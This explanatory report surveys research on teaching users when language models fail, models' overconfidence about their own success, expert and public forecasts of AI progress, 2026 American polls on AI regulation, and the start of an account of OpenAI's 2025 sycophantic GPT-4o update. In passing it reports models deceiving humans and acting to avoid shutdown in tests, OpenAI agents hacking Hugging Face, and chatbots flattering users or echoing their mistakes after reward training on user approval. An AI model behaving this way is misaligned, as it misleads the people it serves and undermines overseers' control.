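Users who cannot spot a wrong answer by reading it might still learn which kinds of question not to ask the model. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues grouped the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, had a language model describe what each group had in common, and taught people the descriptions. This teaching did not make people's answers more accurate when they had GPT-3.5's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

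One possibility was that the errors had no pattern to teach. To test this, researchers sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, so there was a pattern to teach. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. There may therefore be less to teach this way about better models, and lessons go out of date when a new model replaces the old one.

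Automatic methods were not good at finding these patterns. A model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each method's descriptions matched the known ones. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25, and a description that scores 3 often leaves out something essential. Showing GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common worked better, averaging between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and subject.

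The 2023 team may also have been wrong to judge its lessons by whether users' answers improved. A user can learn that a model is bad at statistics and still be unable to solve a statistics problem, in which case the lesson works but the user's answers don't improve. This happened to the participants who saw matched wording. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from 2023, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail.

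The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Accuracy on elementary mathematics rose from 60% to 92%, but on questions about machine learning it fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without lessons. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers recruited them after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task, so teaching the general public would probably be harder.

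General warnings have also had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not stop its false claims from influencing their reasoning. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that a lesson on AI and prompting reduced how often a chatbot repeated users' mistakes back to them as advice, but did not prevent it.

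### Whether a model can warn its users

A model that could predict its own failures could warn users, who would not have to learn when it tends to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

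Some models learned from failure. The researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half of the contracts and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. All the models made sensible choices given their own estimates of success, so their losses came from errors in those estimates.

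A third test used longer tasks. Ten models attempted 499 software repairs, taking up to 70 actions on each, and estimated their chance of success after every action. The Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason before answering were no better than the others. Several Sonnet models became much better at telling success from failure when the researchers asked them to review the finished work, which suggests that a product should ask the model for a warning at the end.

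The newest models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Evidence from 2026 is patchy but suggests the same thing. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence grew as questions became harder. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

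Training may be part of the cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on example answers tend to be well calibrated, while models trained on rewards become overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also reports that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. To counter this, a developer could present the model's answer as the user's, then ask the model how likely the answer is to be right.

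Users may still misread an accurate warning. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about such warnings. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that it was an 85% match to its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

### The reader's share and the product's

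The discrimination scores from Steyvers and colleagues roughly show how much of readers' misjudgment came from the model's limits and how much from the wording of its explanations. GPT-3.5's own confidence scored 0.75, so even a reader who could see it would have missed many errors because of the model's limits. Readers scored 0.59, and matching the wording to the model's confidence closed about 65% of the gap between the two scores. It closed about 51% of the gap for GPT-4o mini and 35% for PaLM 2. The readers had received no training, so this part of their misjudgment came from explanations that didn't convey the model's confidence. The true shares are probably a little lower because of how the researchers chose the cut-offs.

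Readers caused some of the remaining gap by trusting longer explanations more, although the extra length was no evidence of whether the answer was right. Developers may have made this worse. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people prefer long, detailed answers, and that training on those preferences makes models too convincing.

Companies have reasons both for and against making their products more candid. Naveed and Fain found that people liked a more accurate chatbot less. But when Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence label than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. This gives companies a reason to avoid false confidence, but only if users eventually find out which answers were wrong.

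Readers also need to be able to act on a warning. A lawyer who learns that a citation is doubtful can look up the case, or the product could run that search itself. A client who gets advice on whether to accept a settlement has no such source to check, so they have to know the subject or ask someone who does.

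## Forecasts of AI progress by the public and by experts

Lawmakers and managers have to judge the answers AI gives now and also guess what it will be able to do in a few years, when their rules and contracts will still apply. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected such guesses about once a month since June 2025. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute asks the same questions of experts, members of the American public and people with an unusually good forecasting record.

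*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament on world politics.

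About 1,400 members of the public take part. The Forecasting Research Institute weights their answers to match the US population, but most had already worked through its earlier, demanding projects. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. The public participants have probably thought harder about the future of AI than most Americans. Not everyone answers every survey. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

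### How the panel scores a forecast

Participants can win prizes for accuracy, so the institute needs a scoring rule that rewards them for saying what they believe. For events that either happen or don't, it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better. Someone who really believes in a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of

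0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

The expected score would rise to 0.30 if the same person said 100% to sound decisive, or to 0.25 if they said 50% to be safe.

When forecasting quantities, participants usually give a median and two outer values. Someone whose lower value for the share of work hours assisted by AI is 9% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below that. The scoring rule for this lower value penalises each point the outcome falls below it three times as heavily as each point the outcome rises above it, so participants have an incentive to choose a number that the outcome will probably exceed.

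### Where the public expects less

In the first three surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Across the 68 forecasts where the number clearly indicated how fast AI would progress, the public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% and faster progress in 21%.

The two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. A quarter of the experts put AI-assisted work at 9% or less, which is below the public's median.

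The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, published in June, found a wide gap between the public's forecasts and those of experts and superforecasters. One question was based on the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI on software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median member of the public expected a model to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert eight hours by 2037. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

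The three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. By the end of 2026, the public expected this to reach 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. The public's median forecasts therefore imply one doubling in eight months, then a slowdown to about one every seven years. These medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have held both views. But members of the public may also have given less thought to how a fast trend compounds.

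In the next survey, conducted in May and June, members of the public and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's median estimate was about half the superforecasters' (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

| Median forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
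|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of new US drugs from drugs found with AI, 2040 | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| Year in which AI handles eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

In June and July 2026, the panel considered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin.

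### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to advances in AI that later occurred.

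| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of 8.6% for the olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.84, and one of 2.3% gets 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One surprise does not prove poor calibration, since events with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not four times as strong, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them.

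The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because they were more optimistic about their own field. The tournament's climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about theirs, which made their forecast for hydrogen less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50.

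Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both beat a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile. The questions covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects as well as AI, so this comparison doesn't show how the public did on AI alone.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than those of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. But assuming no change would have produced a very inaccurate forecast for the olympiad.

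### Panel forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the newer panel's forecasts are already out of date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a panelist, had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 19% when the panel first considered it in 2025. The median expert forecast a best score of 75% for the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

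The experts also underestimated progress on hard programming problems. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that four earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but GPT-5.2 still reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

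On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey ended, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the experts'. In October, Todd thought models were on track to handle 6-hour tasks by the end of the year.

The median expert had given AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

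A quarter of the panel's experts had put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more. Many of the optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Most of the pessimists did not mention this, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

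AI progress surprised forecasters mainly in mathematics and programming. Most expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. The typical forecast was 4%, a much smaller miss than on FrontierMath.

Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations more than the public has. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

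### Faults in the questions

The panel's most criticised question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to that scenario.

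In November 2025, readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23 out of 100 panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but would give that scenario almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute agreed and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction also changes the meaning of an apparent exception to the public's caution. Murphy and colleagues had presented the public's average answer of 26% as a higher chance of rapid progress, but these participants were predicting what panelists would say in 2030. A later question about human-level AI avoided this confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree it existed before 2100. The experts' median answer was 80%.

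Other faults were smaller. The institute dropped a question about AI in schools because participants read it in opposite ways. It also told participants that AI assisted with 2% of work hours, a figure from an early draft of a study whose later version implied about 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% was nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the better estimate.

A precise question can also exclude a closely related event. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models had already been released.

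Short summaries of the panel's results can also mislead. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post made superforecasters sound more confident that AI would soon beat them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter. De Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its own test. A year earlier, he had written that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

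### When experts and the public disagree

When experts and the public give different forecasts, the difference alone doesn't show who is closer. In 2025, the public's forecast for the FrontierMath score was 25 points below the experts', so anyone who treated the experts' forecast as correct would have put the public's error at 25 points. The score has since reached 94%, so the public was at least 44 points too low and the experts at least 19.

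The problem is clearer in the forecast for self-driving cars, where the public's 12% lies between the superforecasters' 8% and the experts' 20%. Calling the public too pessimistic assumes that the experts are right and the superforecasters wrong. Past accuracy is of limited help in judging forecasts about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of long-term risks.

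The tournament gives some reason to trust experts over the public when nothing else is known, but it does not measure the public's error.

Even proof that people underestimate AI's abilities would not show that they misjudge its failures. Someone who expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath may know that chatbots invent court cases, while someone who expected 94% may cite an invented case in a court filing. The two mistakes also affect policy differently. Legislators who underestimate what models can do may not require tests for dangerous abilities, and those who misjudge how models fail may let an unreliable system decide benefit claims.

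The question about major harm covers both failures of AI and harm from AI that works well. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An infrastructure error is a failure of the AI, but a successful cyberattack may need a very capable one. The public's 35% could therefore mean that people expect AI to remain weak or to be reliable.

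## What the 2026 polls show about trust and support for regulation

Opinion polls mostly measure how people feel about AI and what they think governments should do about it, whereas the forecasting panel asked for dates and probabilities. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% of American adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% want independent safety standards for AI companies. According to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026), the pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

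The exact question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. People can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, so the 73% doesn't measure how many expect a catastrophe. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll that came closer to measuring this, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. That poll left out people who are not registered to vote and took place in late May and early June, before OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, but the difference in wording probably explains most of the gap between 27% and 73%.

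The question about safety standards did include a drawback, that the standards might slow AI development. But it didn't specify who would write them or what would happen to a model that failed, so people who supported them may have had very different laws in mind. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

### How wording changes the result

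In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data. They came from Pew, Quinnipiac, Ipsos, Gallup (2026) and the University of Pennsylvania (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Four of them allow a direct comparison of positive and negative answers.

| Survey (2026) | Adults | Question | Negative | In between | Positive |
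|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm or more good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years? | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life? | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Roser is right that every survey leans negative, but how far they lean depends heavily on the answers offered. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions, but only Gallup offered a middle answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, the negative share was 16 points higher and the positive share 25 points higher. This suggests that many people who choose the middle answer would lean positive if they had to pick a side, although people may also judge AI's effect on their own daily lives more favorably than its effect in general.

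Questions about the pace of AI show a smaller effect. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", and hardly anyone was unsure. Since the "too fast" share was almost the same as Pew's, people who are undecided apparently choose "about right" or "too slow" when a pollster presses them for an answer.

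The alternative offered in a poll question can affect the results far more than a middle answer can. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In that survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, describes a 2025 survey that let people rate several policies separately. In that survey, 64% supported an immediate pause.

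| Survey | Alternative to a halt | Support for a halt until AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | None, each policy rated separately | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing down, and two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Campaigners could truthfully put Americans' support for a pause at almost two thirds or at a fifth, depending on which side they are on. In Quinnipiac's poll, slowing AI development was the most popular choice (47%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

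Support for some kind of safety rule is much steadier. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The institute used opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and Roser excludes such polls because they can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel. The effect of changing the alternative offered is more trustworthy than the percentages, because both results come from the same survey.

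Answers about China also depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important. But slightly fewer than half of the people in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China an extremely or very important goal for government AI policy (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Fox News made voters choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, only two in ten chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

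Some poll questions push people towards an answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance" by developing nuclear or biological weapons or blackmailing users. It then asked whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe. Sixty-three percent said yes to the first question, which may also have influenced answers to the second.

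Rival polls on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, show how much a sponsor's wording can affect the results. In August 2024, the AI Policy Institute told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. About 70% supported it and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting the bill, described a new state agency, orders from bureaucrats and fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups. It found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber's description was more misleading, because the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the Institute's description left out the opponents' main argument, that the bill would drive investment out of the state.

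### Use without trust

In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% used AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Yet according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly.

Other polls give higher figures for use because they count it differently. YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had tried at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. This online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 did not use random sampling, so it may have missed some people who avoid technology.

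Polls find little trust in the companies that make or use AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses that use AI "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust in politicians on AI is also low. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans on the issue, and 39% trusted neither party.

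People can want more AI regulation and still distrust the government to regulate. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in Pew's survey, 67% did not trust it to do so. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 35% would hold both views. Someone who thinks the government has failed to act has a reason to want more regulation and to doubt that it will come. They may also prefer a different regulator. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide whether to develop advanced AI, with technology companies fourth.

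Party differences also depend on the question. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The AI Policy Institute asked about mandatory standards rather than the government's record, and found support among 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. Some Republicans may want stricter rules but hesitate to criticise a Republican administration. The party gap was larger in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

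People who use AI without trusting it often distinguish between help and control. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans, parole or several other matters. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March about AI that was provably more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human involved, 14% only a human and 3% only the AI. Evidence that a model makes fewer errors would therefore not satisfy most people. Wanting both is reasonable if people and models make different mistakes, as they do on simple picture and mathematics questions.

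American polls are a poor guide to world opinion, because people in many other countries have more trust in their governments to regulate AI and are less concerned about the technology. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and 16% in South Korea.

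### Whether knowledge changes what people want

If misjudgment shapes what people want from the law, people who know more about AI should want something different. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country and 9% expected it to help, while heavy users split evenly, with 29% on each side. The two groups differed much less on policy, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users saying the government had done too little.

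However, people who use AI daily did little better than average when the Rutgers researchers asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the average was 48%, about what someone would get by guessing between two answers. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents.

Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found a stronger link between knowledge and policy. The polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults what AI can already do, then sorted them by how many of 16 answers were right. Of the high scorers, 72% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should do so only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. Of the low scorers, 49% thought so. (The survey reports a similar gap for AI at the level of a human expert, but its figures for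 high scorers add up to 109%, so at least one must be wrong.)

The institute wants strict limits on advanced AI, and people who share its worries have an advantage on its measure of knowledge. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive humans and that it can act to avoid being shut down. Models have done both in tests, so these are fair questions. But someone who knows about such tests will probably be more worried than someone who knows only how models produce text. The result is therefore better evidence that support for stricter rules is linked to knowing about AI's dangers than that it is linked to knowing about AI in general.

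Age could explain part of the link too. Among the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older, while 36% of the low scorers were under 35. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The low scorers were also less likely to consider curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (68%, compared with 91% of high scorers), so some of them may have had weaker opinions about everything in the survey.

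By contrast, people who rate their own knowledge highly are less cautious. In the same survey, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people working in AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. So knowledge can appear to make people more cautious or less cautious, depending on whether a poll tests their knowledge or asks them to rate it themselves.

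Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found a related pattern in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI* (2025). Across several studies, people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI. They did not rate it as more capable or ethical than other people did, but they were more likely to find it magical. The link between lower scores and willingness to use AI was weaker for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities. These findings could help explain why better-informed people are more cautious, but people who are willing to use AI may still want it regulated.

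AI professionals, who presumably know the most about AI, are more optimistic about it than the public. In an earlier Pew survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 other people, most of them in Europe. It found that 31% of the practitioners and 4% of the others thought companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted material without consent. The participants came through university mailing lists, social media and a site for exchanging surveys, so they do not represent any country. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may also have a personal interest, because easier access to data helps their careers. Comparisons like these therefore cannot show whether professionals differ from the public because they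 know more or because they have more to gain.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work, and economic growth of 2.5% a year. The experts strongly favoured targeted economic policies such as retraining workers. The public supported those but also wanted broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

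Since the typical forecasts were so similar, the public's wish for broader measures probably does not come mainly from misjudging AI's effect on the economy. People may value security more than economists do, or know less about what a job guarantee would cost, and correcting their forecasts would not resolve either difference.

None of these surveys measured people's views before and after teaching them about AI, so they don't show whether knowledge changes those views. Still, ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason people support regulation, because support is high among heavy AI users and highest among people who score well on a knowledge test, even if the test is biased.

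### From opinion to law

Public misjudgment can shape the law only if lawmakers also act on what the public wants. In September 2026, the day before Quinnipiac published its poll, Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. But voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey had preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Similarly, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 even though its supporters' polls showed majorities in favor. Public pressure may still have helped bring the companies to the White House, but nobody has measured that effect.

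Lawmakers can ignore these majorities partly because few people vote on the issue. In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, while about 2% held that belief and did.

AI became a major issue in the midterm elections that autumn, largely because of jobs and data centres. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Annenberg measured five attitudes in both spring and summer, including views on regulation and on AI's effect on the country. Only the two about local data centres changed significantly, with opposition rising from 49% to 61%.

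According to Claims Journal, many candidates of both parties ran against AI expansion because of voters' misgivings. This is the clearest sign in the polls that politicians respond to public opinion on AI, but it has little to do with how well people understand language models. Someone who opposes a data centre because of rising electricity prices may know exactly how a chatbot works. The link between voters' misgivings and candidates' positions is also a journalist's interpretation, and candidates may have had other reasons.

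Advocates act as if polls influence lawmakers. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in contested congressional districts. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall, who lobbies for AI legislation, as saying that voters "want lawmakers to act". Choosing those districts makes sense if the aim is to worry politicians who could lose their seats, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a vote.

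Stronger evidence that public opinion can affect legislators' votes comes from outside AI. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the results for their own districts to a random half of the state's representatives. Those who received them were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, and because they were chosen at random, the information must have caused the difference. But the experiment concerned a simple question about money, whereas a legislator who learns that 86% of voters want "independent safety standards" still has to decide what the standards should say.

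That decision could bring misjudgments into the law without public opinion playing any part. Lin's examples of journal policies and court orders come closest to showing this, because some of the misconceptions appear in the rules themselves. But editors and judges wrote those rules, and there is no comparable study of legislators.

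## The 2025 ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

A law that sets safety standards for AI will probably require developers to test their models before release. How much the law protects people depends on what those tests can find. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after putting it through several kinds of checks. Within days, users complained that it flattered them, and the company withdrew it.

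OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared in the week of the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with much more detail. In both, the company is explaining its own mistake, so its admissions are more convincing than the reasons it gives.

### What changed in training

In the reward stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

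The April update combined several changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of users and fresher data, which had looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change added a reward signal based on clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

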